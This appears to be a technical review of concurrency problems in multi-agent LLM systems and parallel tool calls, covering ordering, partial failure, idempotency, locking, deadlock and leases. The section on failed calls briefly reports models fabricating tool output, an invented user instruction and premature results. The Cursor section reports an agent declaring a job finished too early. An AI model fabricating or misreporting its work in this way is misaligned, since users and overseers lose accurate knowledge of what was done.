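More direct evidence on shared work comes from CAID, a system for coding agents, in which agents with separate worktrees succeeded in 63.3 percent of cases, against 55.5 percent in a shared workspace. CodeR's success rate at resolving reported software bugs fell from 22 to 10 percent when its developers removed the graph that puts dependent tasks in order. That shows the value of ordering, but the graph is also a plan, and agents without a plan can fail for many reasons. MegaAgent took 800 seconds with parallel groups of agents and 4,505 seconds without them, but this comparison measures only speed and is not evidence about corrupted data.

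Yang and colleagues also answer four objections: that better models will resolve conflicts by themselves, that existing database techniques are enough, that copies of the data only need to agree eventually, and that developers already have the tools they need. All four concern the remedy rather than the possibility that most of the failures in the two studies have a different cause.

### Other explanations for the same failures

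Liu and colleagues favor a reasoning explanation, arguing that agents often gather enough information but fail to combine it. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88 percent with partial credit but only 62 percent when answers had to be fully correct. Poor division of work may also contribute. When the researchers added a planning round before the agents exchanged data, success with direct messages rose from 39.9 to 47.2 percent on the middle difficulty level and from 11.5 to 17.8 percent on the hardest. Both gains are modest, and each configuration ran only once.

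Liu and colleagues also describe checkpoints in the successful runs, where agents confirmed that they understood each other before continuing. They recommend turning these into formal protocols, which is close to what Yang and colleagues want. A barrier can therefore be a good remedy even when the failure was one agent's bad decision.

Cemri and colleagues explain misalignment as a weakness in *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and intend. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from such failures, adopts this view, describing agents that fail to track each other's roles, knowledge or intentions correctly. It is hard to tell from a trace whether a failure comes from weak theory of mind or from concurrency. An agent that doesn't know another agent has renamed a function has failed to track the other agent's work, and it has also relied on a stale read. A better model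 might suspect the change and check for it, but a version check would catch it regardless of the model.

A failure can also have more than one cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure. Its taxonomy comes from incorrect runs with several rounds of discussion, so readers can use it to see how such failures develop but not to estimate how often multi-agent systems in general fail.

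### What a rate would require

Neither study gives a rate for races, or a lower or upper limit. Every failure that Yang and colleagues attribute to concurrency could have another cause. Races could also be hidden in categories they don't count, for example if a stale import breaks the code and an annotator records only that nobody tested it. Yang and colleagues say that current evaluations cannot distinguish capability failures from concurrency failures. In their example, a system succeeds 70 percent of the time and loses a hypothetical 20 percent more to stale reads alone, but the reported success rate would not show that loss.

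An experiment could measure the difference by running the same tasks concurrently and one after another. In that example, success would rise from 70 to 90 percent if running the agents serially removed the stale reads and changed nothing else. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 5. The method only works for tasks that agents can complete separately, which rules out those in Silo-Bench. It could also overstate the effect of races, because an agent that starts later can learn from finished work and may misunderstand less.

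With complete logs, researchers could make a stricter count by finding failed runs whose precedence graph contains a cycle, then checking whether the same agents succeed in some serial order. Even then, the rate would apply only to similar workloads. Khan's agents in Letta lost most of their appends, while agents that only send each other messages about fixed data have no shared value to overwrite. A single percentage for all multi-agent systems would mostly depend on which systems the researchers chose.

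## Ordering, partial failure and repeated actions in a batch of parallel tool calls

A single agent can cause a race condition on its own if its harness runs all the calls in a batch at once, because two of those calls can conflict over the same file just as calls from two agents can. The harness has the advantage of receiving the whole list of calls, so it can control which ones overlap. But the list often doesn't show which calls depend on each other, and after a failure it may be unclear which calls took effect.

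### Where the time savings come from

The harness returns the results of a batch together, so the model waits for the slowest call. *TomasuLLM* (2026), a preprint on starting tool calls early, approximates a session's length by adding up the inference time and the slowest call's time for every turn.

Suppose that inference takes 10 seconds per turn and that an agent needs three calls of 3 seconds each. (The numbers are invented.)

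| How the agent makes the calls | Time |
|---|---|
| Three turns with one call each | 3 × (10 + 3) = 39 seconds |
| One batch, calls run one after another | 10 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19 seconds |
| One batch, calls run at the same time | 10 + 3 = 13 seconds |

Most of the time saved comes from writing the three calls in one turn, and that saving remains even if the harness runs them in sequence. Running them in sequence therefore adds little time for quick operations such as file edits, but much more for three five-minute test suites.

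A developer can also switch batches off with OpenAI's one-call limit or the `disable_parallel_tool_use` setting in Anthropic's interface. Anthropic's setting limits the model to at most one call per response, or exactly one if the model has to use a tool. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* adds that the setting must be included in the request that produces the calls, because it has no effect on calls the model has already written.

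In the example, turning off batching raises the time from 19 seconds to 39, but it lets the model read each result before writing the next call. Running a batch's calls in sequence doesn't allow this, because the model wrote them all before any results came back.

### Deciding which calls may overlap

Harnesses differ in which tool calls they run concurrently by default. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, runs all the calls in a turn concurrently unless the developer chooses its sequential option. Claude's Agent SDK runs only read-only tools concurrently.

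Reads can safely overlap because they don't affect each other. For any other pair of calls, safety depends on what the calls touch. Simultaneous edits to different files are usually harmless, but simultaneous edits to the same file can lose an update. *Multiple concurrent CodeEdit operations in AI Assistant can overwrite each other*, a bug report from the game engine maker Unity, describes this case. The test has Unity's AI assistant edit two parts of one script simultaneously and then check whether both changes survived. The report says the assistant "confirms the issue", so the evidence rests partly on the assistant's own account.

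A harness can apply the rule in one pass through the batch. It groups consecutive reads and runs each group in parallel. When it reaches a write, it waits for the current group to finish, runs the write alone and then starts a new group. Shell commands are hard to classify because the same tool can list a directory or delete it. Running every shell command alone is cautious, but it delays harmless ones such as searches.

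Running a write alone protects the other calls only if the harness waits for the write to finish. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has run subagents in the background by default since July 2026 so that the main agent can keep working. A subagent started in one batch may therefore still be editing files while the harness runs later batches.

Independent calls can also interfere with each other because they share a machine. The OpenHands project, which develops an open-source coding agent, warns that calls can wait forever for resources held by each other, or together exhaust memory or network connections. *PeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, describes agents that start every independent call at once, regardless of the machine's capacity.

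### A branch checkout beside two file reads

Suppose an agent's working directory is on the branch `main`. In one batch, the model makes three calls: switch to the branch `release`, read `api.py` and read `client.py`. If the harness starts all three together, it may read `api.py` before Git updates the files and `client.py` afterwards. The model then has `api.py` from `main` and `client.py` from `release`. All three calls succeeded, and the file contents don't show which branch they came from. If the two files use different names for the same function, the model may try to fix a mismatch that exists on neither branch.

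A harness that runs the checkout alone and then both reads avoids the problem, but it has to keep the model's order. If it moved the reads ahead of the checkout, it would return two files that match each other but come from the wrong branch.

A run can be serializable and still fail this requirement. The mixed result is what the agent would get by reading `api.py`, switching branches and then reading `client.py`, one at a time. The run is therefore serializable if each call counts as a transaction, even though the agent needed a particular order.

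According to Anthropic, Claude puts dependent calls in separate turns but might occasionally batch them, for example creating a resource and updating it. Anthropic advises running them all anyway. If the update fails because the resource doesn't exist yet, the harness returns the error and Claude requests the update again. This works when a missing prerequisite causes an error, but the checkout example produces no error because both files exist on both branches.

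*ParaAgent* (2026), a preprint on agents that act in parallel, uses a language model to judge whether one tool must finish before another. The judge's instructions distinguish two kinds of strict dependency:

- In a *value* dependency, the later tool needs an argument that only the earlier tool can supply, such as an order number.
- In a *state* dependency, the later tool needs something that the earlier tool creates or changes.

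A value dependency tends to keep the calls in separate turns, because the model can't write the later call without the order number unless it makes one up. A state dependency has no such safeguard. In the checkout example, the model had the branch name and both file paths from the start, so it could write all three calls at once.

According to *PeakBench*, agents may assume a dependency that doesn't exist and run calls in sequence unnecessarily, or miss a real one and cause an error.

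Khan tested what happens when a model batches calls whose order matters. The test used LangGraph, an agent framework whose standard tool-running component starts all the calls of a turn concurrently, so their effects occurred in the order in which the calls finished. In 4 of 12 batches of two calls and all 18 batches of five, this order differed from the one in which the model, gpt-4o-mini, had written the calls. The increase is unsurprising, since five calls that finish in random order keep their original order only once in 120 times.

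Khan then replaced the component with one that waits for each call to finish before starting the next, and none of 33 batches was reordered. The replacement runs nothing in parallel, not even harmless reads. Khan presents the test as proof that the fault exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Models also differed sharply in whether they batched such calls, so an application that works with one model may fail after a switch to another.

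### When one call fails

A user's report in Claude Code's public issue tracker describes a batch of five edits to different files. One edit failed because the file no longer contained the text it was meant to replace. Claude Code then cancelled the other four edits with the message "Sibling tool call errored", and the model had to request them again.

Anthropic later narrowed this behaviour, according to its *Changelog*. From version 2.1.72, released on 10 March 2026, a failed file read, web fetch or file search no longer cancelled the rest of its batch, though an error in a shell command still did. On 2 June, Anthropic stopped shell errors from cancelling the batch too, so each call now returns its own result. Ishikawa (2026), in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161*, places this second change in that version and describes it as making batches of commands more robust.

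Around the time of the June change, users also reported that the model invented results. In one report, a partly cancelled batch seemed to have come back empty, and the model made up tool output and an instruction from the user. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 gave results before its parallel tasks had finished. These reports are unverified and don't establish that cancellation was the cause.

Anthropic has acknowledged similar behaviour in a different setting, background agents. Its release notes for 15 July describe a change so that Claude waits for these agents to finish "instead of fabricating results". A week earlier, Anthropic had changed the notifications from background tasks to state that no human had given any input, so that Claude wouldn't act on invented approvals.

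What to do after a failure matters most when calls have side effects. Suppose a batch is meant to create three calendar events and the second call fails.

| Policy | Events 1 and 3 | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the other calls | May or may not exist, depending on how far each call got | Event 2 failed and the other calls were cancelled |
| Let every call finish, but report one error for the batch | Both exist | Something in the batch failed |
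| Let every call finish and return every result, with errors marked | Both exist | Events 1 and 3 exist and event 2 failed |

If the model responds to a single error by repeating the whole batch, it creates events 1 and 3 twice. With every result in its context, it can repeat just the call that failed. Anthropic's interface supports this policy by rejecting any message that doesn't include a result for every call and by providing a field for marking a result as an error. A harness could still meet the requirement with an empty result, which would leave the model to guess whether the call succeeded.

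Cancelling makes sense when a later call shouldn't happen unless an earlier one succeeds. If a batch backs up a database and then deletes old records, a failed backup should stop the deletion. This only works if the harness runs the two in order, because otherwise it may delete the records before the backup fails.

If a harness cancels calls, it should distinguish those that never started from those it interrupted. *Sibling Tool Call Errored Cascades from One Failed Tool in a Batch*, a page of advice for the open-source agent gptme, recommends finding the call that actually failed and retrying only that one. Its example uses file reads, which are safe to repeat anyway. But an interrupted shell command may have done part of its work, so the agent has to inspect the result before running the command again.

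### When the reply is lost

A harness can mark an error only if it detects that a call failed. Sometimes the action takes effect but the reply never arrives, or arrives with the wrong status. *Edit_file lies about status*, a July 2025 bug report for the code editor Cursor, describes edits that appeared in the file although the tool had reported failure. The agent then retried the same changes and failed because the file had already changed. This is one user's account, but it shows how an incorrect error message can lead an agent to repeat a completed action.

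Outside services make the problem harder because the harness can't check their state by looking at a file. Many agents reach these services through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now returns an error if a remote MCP tool doesn't respond for five minutes, which keeps the session from hanging forever. But the error doesn't indicate whether the request never arrived, the service is still working, or the service finished and its reply was lost.

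In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) record events in the world separately from the information the agent's software has about them. In their example, an invoice payment goes through, but the software has no confirmation of the outcome, so it sends the request again and pays the invoice twice.

An *idempotency key* prevents this. It is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that a repeat of the request has no second effect. With an invented payment of £400, the difference looks like this:

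| Event | Without a key | With the key K7 |
|---|---|---|
| The harness requests the payment | The service charges £400 | The service charges £400 and stores the result under K7 |
| The reply disappears | The outcome is unknown | The outcome is unknown |
| The harness repeats the request | The service charges £400 again | The service finds K7 and returns the stored result |
| Total charged | £800 | £400 |

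An idempotency key has to stay the same across retries of one payment and differ between separate payments. A harness can ensure this for its own retries by creating and saving the key before the first attempt. But if the model responds to a timeout by writing a new tool call, that call has a new identifier, so the harness can't use the identifier as the key. It also can't safely derive the key from the amount and the recipient, because the user may want to make two identical payments. The model or the harness has to record that both calls belong to one intended payment.

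A model may also write the second request differently. Trofimov and Novikov point out that repeating a nondeterministic operation can produce a different effect instead of a duplicate. For example, an agent might retry a hotel booking with another room type. Even if the retry used the same key, the service would have to decide whether to return the original booking or reject the changed request.

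### Eight anomalies at the boundary with outside tools

A duplicate payment is one of eight faults in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue. Several involve *compensation*, an action meant to reverse an earlier one. In the catalogue, a workflow either *commits*, meaning the agent treats the job as complete, or *aborts*.

| Anomaly | Example | What would help to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent repeats an unconfirmed payment, and both payments go through | A tool that recognises repeated requests |
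| Missing committed effect | The agent assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded and completes the order, but no payment took place | A reliable way to look up the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it happened | Checking the outcome before the refund |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip, but a non-refundable ticket remains | A way to reverse the action, or to delay it |
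| Premature externalization | The agent sends a job offer before approval, and the approval is then denied | A trial run or a temporary hold |
| Contaminated speculation | One branch of the work sends invitations naming a room, and another branch cancels the room | Tracking which actions depend on which |
| Conflicting externalization | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates made from the same version | Coordination at the shared resource |
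| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it | Control over who sees the offer, and when |

The first three rows cover what an agent can do while an action's outcome is unknown: repeat the action, assume it succeeded or try to reverse it. A blind refund counts as an anomaly even if the payment went through and the refund was correct, because the agent issued it without evidence. Contaminated speculation is like a dirty read, except that the agent depends on an effect in the outside world rather than a database value.

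The faults can occur even if every call succeeds. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget by €100. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. Running the bookings in sequence wouldn't have helped if the model had written both calls in one batch. The agent needed to add up both prices before booking anything.

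Trofimov and Novikov derive the catalogue by reasoning about how control can be lost, so it doesn't show how often each anomaly occurs. They don't claim that it is complete. It leaves out stale reads, planning errors and the order of effects within one run, so it doesn't cover the checkout example. They compare the stated features of six research systems with the catalogue, and none covers all eight anomalies.

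They identify four limits on what an agent's software can guarantee if it can only call a tool and has no further cooperation from it:

1. If the tool offers no way to establish what happened, the software can't both finish the workflow and guarantee a correct result. Every way of proceeding risks an anomaly: a duplicate if it repeats the action, a missing effect if it commits, a mistaken refund if it compensates, and residue if it aborts. It can avoid the risk by waiting, but then it may wait forever.
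2. If two actions conflict and neither is reversible, no general method can repair the result afterwards. Something has to put them in order beforehand.
3. If an outsider has reacted to an action, reversing the action doesn't reverse the reaction.
4. If a workflow needs several irreversible actions from different tools, the software can't make them happen all together or not at all. It may crash after some of them. To avoid this, the tools would have to support a preparation step before the final commit.

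Trofimov and Novikov present these limits as consequences of their definitions and leave formal proofs to later work. Because of the first limit, better retry logic in a harness can't replace an idempotency key or a way to look up the outcome, both of which require support from the tool.

### What MCP annotations can and cannot tell a harness

Since its March 2025 revision, MCP has let providers label a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or open-world (interacting with outside systems). These *annotations* are optional yes-or-no hints, and the protocol doesn't enforce them. Claude's Agent SDK relies on the read-only hint when it schedules custom tools.

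The idempotent hint is of limited use for retries. It indicates that an agent can safely repeat a call, but it provides no idempotency key. A tool that accepts a key can declare it only as an ordinary input, so an agent has to find it separately for each tool. No annotation specifies how to look up an outcome or reverse an action.

A hint about one tool also isn't enough to determine whether two writes may overlap. Trofimov and Novikov contrast adding to a number, which isn't safe to repeat, with deleting something, which is. But two additions give the same total in either order, while the result of a deletion can depend on whether another call updates the record before or after it. A harness therefore needs information about how the two operations interact. Two reads are an exception, because they can run together if both tools are correctly labeled as read-only.

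To find out how providers use the annotations, Trofimov and Novikov examined the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. They queried 9,234 remote servers, of which 4,838 returned a list of tools, and recorded the annotations on 98,291 tools. They didn't call any tools, and they excluded servers that run only on the user's own machine.

At first sight, annotations are common. But one publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools and set all four fields on every one of them, which changes the picture considerably:

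| Share of tools | All publishers | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |

Many existing annotations carry little information. Providers set the destructive field on 65.8 percent of tools, but the field has no meaning for a tool labelled read-only. Only 12.9 percent of tools had a meaningful value, and 3.1 percent were labelled destructive. Excluding the largest publisher barely changes these two figures.

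The census doesn't show whether the annotations are correct. It also misses protections that a tool has but that aren't in its annotations. For example, a payment service might reject duplicates internally, but an agent that relies on the annotations can't tell.

The November 2025 revision of MCP introduced experimental *tasks*, which address part of the lost-reply problem. When a server runs a call as a task, it returns an identifier that the client can use to check the task's status until the work ends. According to Anthropic, Claude Code added support for tasks in its terminal version on 6 November 2026. It moves such a call to the background and passes the result to Claude when the task finishes. If the connection breaks after the identifier arrives, the client can check the status again. But as Trofimov and Novikov point out, the reply carrying the identifier can also be lost, and the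 client then has no record of whether the task started.

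## Dividing the work and locking what is shared

A harness can safely order the calls in a batch because it has the whole list. It has no such list for agents that run their own loops, because they choose their calls as they go. One way to prevent conflicts between these agents is to divide the work in advance so that no two write to the same file or record. Another is to let them share files and records but make them take turns.

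### Separate files or a single writer

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists several ways to stop sessions from overwriting each other. Under *file ownership*, each session writes only to its own paths, such as `src/parser/` for one and `docs/` for another. Under a *single writer*, one session does all the editing and the others only review. Neither rule requires an agent to wait for a lock. Users can put either one in the project's instruction file.

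Allowing only one agent to write prevents lost updates between agents, because no other agent can overwrite its changes. The other agents can still search and review in parallel, which suits jobs with a lot of reading and few edits. Stale reads are still possible, since a subagent may list every place where the code uses a function, and the writer may rely on that list after its own edits have made it wrong.

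File ownership lets several agents write at once, but owning separate files doesn't make their tasks independent. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, gives a stricter test. If R is the set of resources a task reads and W the set it writes, tasks A and B are independent only if

W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) = ∅ and W(B) ∩ (R(A) ∪ W(A)) = ∅.

Neither task may write anything that the other reads or writes. Suppose A writes `src/api.py`, and B reads `src/api.py` in order to write `tests/api.py`. The agents own different files, but B's tests may be written for an interface that A has just replaced. The canary run breaks this rule in both directions, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that "Partitioning constrains writes; the bug is in reads."

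Putting dependent tasks in order helps. In the slides' example, one agent first finishes an interface. The parser and the documentation, which both depend on it, can then proceed in parallel, while the integration tests wait for both. *ATM* (2026), a preprint on coordinating coding agents, reports that the CodeTeam system combines file ownership with this kind of scheduling. Some dependencies don't appear in any list of files. Two agents working in separate files may both rely on a data format that nobody has settled yet, and the slides describe such tasks as coupled.

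### When the plan emerges during the work

All of this requires someone to know beforehand what each task will touch. Lyu and colleagues think this is often impossible with agents, because agents form their plans as they work. For example, an agent fixing a login error may trace it to a date library assigned to another agent. It can then leave the error unfixed, ask the other agent and wait, or edit a file outside its area.

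Giving each agent a large area reduces such surprises, but large areas overlap, and agents whose areas overlap have to take turns. In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) proposes a compromise. Before starting, each agent declares one list of what it will change and another of what it might change. Only the first list blocks other agents. When an agent first tries to change something on its second list, a program checks the change against all agents' current claims and grants or refuses it. The program also refuses changes to anything on neither list.

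Nikolaev tried this on six pairs of coding tasks:

| Arrangement | Pairs that started in parallel | Pairs in which both tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 6 | 2 |
| Every possible write claimed at the start | 0 | 6 |
| Possible writes claimed only when needed | 3 | 3 |
| Always one after the other | 0 | 4 |

Nikolaev says the sample is too small for comparisons. The table supports this, because the second and fourth arrangements both ran every pair in sequence, yet one passed six and the other four. The test does show that agents can make changes that even a careful plan leaves out, since the program stopped two runs over changes that were in neither list.

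Agents can also claim files as they work. *AgentRoom* (2026) presents a system in which each coding agent announces to the others which file it is working on. The claims are advisory, so an agent can ignore one. Even so, the preprint reports no semantic conflicts, which are edits that combine without error but don't work together, in its main set of runs. It also reports that Cursor, Claude Code agent teams and JetBrains use file claims in their products.

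### Locks on one call and on a whole workflow

How much a lock protects depends on how long the agent holds it.

With a *per-call lock*, the harness locks a resource just before a tool call and releases it when the call returns, so two calls can't run on the resource at the same time. This doesn't prevent the lost withdrawal in the earlier example, because the harness releases the record after each agent reads the balance and locks it again only for the write. A *workflow lock* would have prevented the loss, because the agent holds it from its first read to its last write, including during the inference in between.

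Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, compared the two on retail orders from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Four agents worked on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. Each read the order, paused to simulate planning, and then wrote. The researchers counted a violation whenever two completed writes formed a loop in the precedence graph. They also ran the agents on different orders, where no conflict was possible. The violations and the first column of waiting times are for 100 runs on the same order:

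| Control | Violations per run | Average wait, same order | Average wait, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Per-call lock | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Workflow lock | 0 | 112.3 ms | 44.9 ms |

The per-call lock did almost nothing to prevent this fault. When the researchers replaced the pause with a real call to GPT-4o-mini, runs with the lock had as many violations as runs without any control: three with four agents and seven with eight. We would expect these counts if every agent read the order before any agent wrote to it, since only the first write would then use current data.

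The workflow lock removed the violations but made three of the four agents wait. Agents working on different orders also had to wait, because one lock covered all the orders. A separate lock for each order would have avoided that waiting.

The 112 ms wait is short because the simulated pause is short. If n agents request a lock at the same moment and each holds it for a time H, the first doesn't wait, the second waits H, the third waits 2H, and so on. The average wait is (n − 1)H/2. With four agents, an average of 112.3 ms implies that each held the lock for about 75 ms. The same holding time fits larger runs on different orders, where the average wait for a single global lock was 564 ms with 16 agents and 2,369 ms with 64. If each agent instead held the lock for two minutes of inference, the average wait would be three minutes with four agents and more than an hour with 64.

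Mohammadi and colleagues were testing their own system, Atomix, and wrote the competing locks themselves. Atomix had no violations and no waiting in this comparison, but their involvement is a reason to be cautious about its lead. There is less reason to doubt that per-call locks fail, because that follows from the order of the reads and writes.

### Two-phase locking and deadlock

*Two-phase locking*, which Yang and colleagues credit to a 1976 paper by Eswaran and others, locks each item separately. A transaction takes a *shared* lock before it reads an item, and several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item. Before it writes, it needs an *exclusive* lock, which it can get only if no other transaction holds a lock on the item. The transaction acquires all its locks in the first phase and releases them in the second. In the version that Lyu and colleagues describe, it keeps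 every lock until it commits.

The two phases make the result serializable. If two transactions conflict over an item, the second can lock it only after the first has released it, and by then the first has acquired every lock it will need. Every arrow in the precedence graph therefore points from a transaction that acquired its last lock earlier to one that acquired its last lock later, so the arrows can't form a loop.

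Locking can cause *deadlock*, in which each transaction waits for a lock that another holds. The two withdrawals deadlock if both agents read the record and keep shared locks on it. A then requests an exclusive lock and waits for B to release its shared lock, while B does the same and waits for A. No update is lost, but neither agent can continue. If A had taken an exclusive lock before reading, B would have waited to read the record and then seen the new balance. But A would have to know when it reads a record that it will later change it, and an agent that is still exploring usually doesn't know this.

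Lyu and colleagues ran the canary tasks again under two-phase locking and recorded such a deadlock:

| Seconds | Repair agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|
| start | lists the deployments and takes a shared lock on the whole list | reads geo's image and takes a shared lock on geo |
| by 16 | asks to change geo and waits for the release agent | asks to create `geo-canary`, which would change the locked list, and waits for the repair agent |
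| about 16 | gets the lock on geo and repairs all three deployments | loses its locks and has to start over |
| after that | keeps its locks until it finishes | tries its first read and waits again |
| up to 53.1 | | repeats its whole task |

A program that looks for loops of waiting agents broke the deadlock at about 16 seconds by making the release agent the *victim*, the transaction that gives up its locks and its work. The canary ended with the correct image, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other. The release agent was idle for about 21 seconds of the run.

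Both agents had read widely at the start, and each then tried to write something the other had read. Agents often work this way, and two-phase locking deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial across the ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to conflict. If the agent aborted to break a deadlock has already changed a live cluster or sent a request to an outside service, the system must undo those actions as well as release the agent's locks.

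Programmers often prevent deadlocks by making everyone take locks in a fixed order. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models for deadlock using the dining philosophers puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork first, nobody can pick up a second one. When the models acted simultaneously without messages, they deadlocked in anywhere from 25 percent of runs (GPT-5.2) to 90 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Agents that chose their moves at random deadlocked in 13 percent.

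Hasan and BusiReddyGari then gave Gemini a rule that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. It had no deadlocks in 20 runs. One round of messages before each move barely helped, with a deadlock rate of 87 percent, but three rounds also brought the rate to zero. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, although an agent could still put its fork down on the next move. The rates therefore overstate how often the agents would have stayed stuck. The rule is also easier to follow in this benchmark than in a codebase, because each philosopher knows from the start which two forks it needs.

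### How a lock limits the number of working agents

A lock can waste most of a team's capacity even if no deadlock occurs. Suppose each agent needs a particular lock for a fraction f of its working time, not counting waits. If the equivalent of n agents is working at full speed, together they need the lock for n × f of the time. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so n can't exceed 1/f.

For example, an agent that needs the lock for four minutes in every ten has f = 0.4, so the team does the work of at most 2.5 agents, however large it is. If a workflow lock covers everything an agent does, f is 1. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents under such a lock completed exactly one transaction per step, even when they used entirely different resources. With Atomix, which coordinates each resource separately, the agents completed about five per step in that case.

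Holding the lock for less time raises the limit. If the agent releases it during inference and needs it for only 24 seconds in every ten minutes, the limit rises to 25. But if the agent reads a value before the inference and writes afterwards, another agent can change the value in between, which the lock was meant to prevent.

Yang and colleagues say that locking "blocks unacceptably" when inference takes seconds to minutes. This is true for resources that every agent needs throughout its task, but not for a resource that agents rarely use, because f is then small even if each holder keeps the lock for minutes.

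### Cursor's coordination file

The company behind the code editor Cursor learned how agents handle locks from experiments with hundreds of agents on a single project, including one to build a web browser from scratch. In the first design, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, all the agents had equal rank and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status. They used a lock to keep two agents from claiming the same task.

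The agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while they still had it. Others tried to acquire it a second time or changed the file without it. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin gives a later and fuller account in *Towards self-driving codebases*, where he puts the throughput at one to three agents and adds that more prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting explicitly on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

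If waiting was the only loss, a throughput of two to three means that agents held the lock for between a third and a half of their working time. Reading and updating a file that only records who is doing what takes a few quick calls, so most of that time was probably inference between the calls, or time after an agent had finished with the file but forgotten to release the lock.

Cursor next replaced the locks with version checks. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Lin calls this simpler and more robust, and says it reduced the overhead but did not end the confusion. In both designs, no agent was responsible for the project as a whole, so the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Work went on for long periods without progress.

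Cursor then returned to dividing the work, but this time had agents divide it. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers carried them out without coordinating with each other. This took several attempts. One version planned everything in advance and could move no faster than its slowest worker. Another gave a single agent so many duties that it stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the job finished too early.

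In the final design, a root planner passes parts of the project to subplanners. Each worker has its own copy of the repository and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. Planners create new tasks as reports come in, so the initial division of work doesn't have to be right. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour.

The system still had bottlenecks. Cursor had added an *integrator*, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because it held up hundreds of workers. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also slowed the work badly, because one small mistake could stop everyone and many agents would then try to fix it at once. Cursor chose to tolerate a small, steady error rate and occasional collisions over the same file. Lin adds that tools such as Git and Cargo, Rust's build tool, use shared locks that can matter when hundreds of agents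 run on one machine, though they hardly affect a single developer.

These are a company's accounts of its own research, without a controlled comparison. The move to planners and workers also changed who chose the tasks and how much each agent had to know, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the locks. The list of mistakes is more informative. Ordinary code can take a lock, update a file and release the lock without forgetting a step, so a harness that did this for the agents would have prevented most of these errors, though it would not have made the agents take on harder tasks.

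### Leases and late holders

A forgotten lock, or one whose holder has crashed, can block everyone indefinitely. A *lease* limits the damage because it expires after a set time. Expiry creates a new danger, however, since the old holder may still be working. In this invented example, each lease lasts five minutes and has a number:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | gets lease 33 and reads the file | |
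| 0:30 | starts a test suite | |
| 5:00 | lease 33 expires while the tests run | gets lease 34 and reads the file |
| 6:00 | | writes its change |
| 7:30 | sees the tests pass and writes the file from its old copy | |

If the write at 7:30 succeeds, it overwrites B's change, which the lease was meant to prevent. A may not know that the lease has expired, because its context contains the message that granted the lease but nothing about its end. Checking the lease just before writing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the lease can expire between the check and the write.

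The file store, or a program that every write passes through, must therefore reject writes from an agent whose lease has expired. Nikolaev does this with *fencing tokens*. Each new lease gets a higher number than the last, and every operation carries its lease's number. Once the program has issued lease 34, it rejects any operation carrying the number 33, even if agent A is still running.

The protection works only if agents can't bypass the program. An agent with an ordinary command shell could write to the file directly. Claim Plane records the expected state of the files, so it detects such a change at the next operation and stops, but by then the file has already changed.

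Choosing the length of a lease is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because agents' working times vary so much. A short lease would reject agent A just because its tests were slow, while a long one would keep the other agents waiting after a crash. The harness could solve both problems by renewing the lease for as long as the agent is running, but this would also preserve a lock that the agent had forgotten to release, as Cursor's agents did.

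### Claimed tasks in the C compiler project

Locks can also cover tasks instead of files. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (dated 5 February 2026 in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that locked tasks. Sixteen agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions that cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. No agent directed the others, and each decided what to do next.

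Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and exchanged changes through a shared Git repository. To claim a task, it added a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks` and pushed the file. If two agents claimed the same task, the second hit a Git conflict and had to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, pushed the result and removed its claim.

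This avoids the bottleneck of Cursor's first design. An agent keeps its claim for the whole task, but the claim blocks only agents that want the same task. All sixteen agents need the shared repository, but only briefly. If an agent used it for two seconds in every twenty minutes, f would be 1/600.

Agents on one machine can make similar claims without Git. The UT Austin slides use `mkdir`, which creates a directory, because only one agent can succeed in creating a directory with a given name. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees*, a developer's post by rulestack (2026), describes using two such locks to queue writes that could collide.

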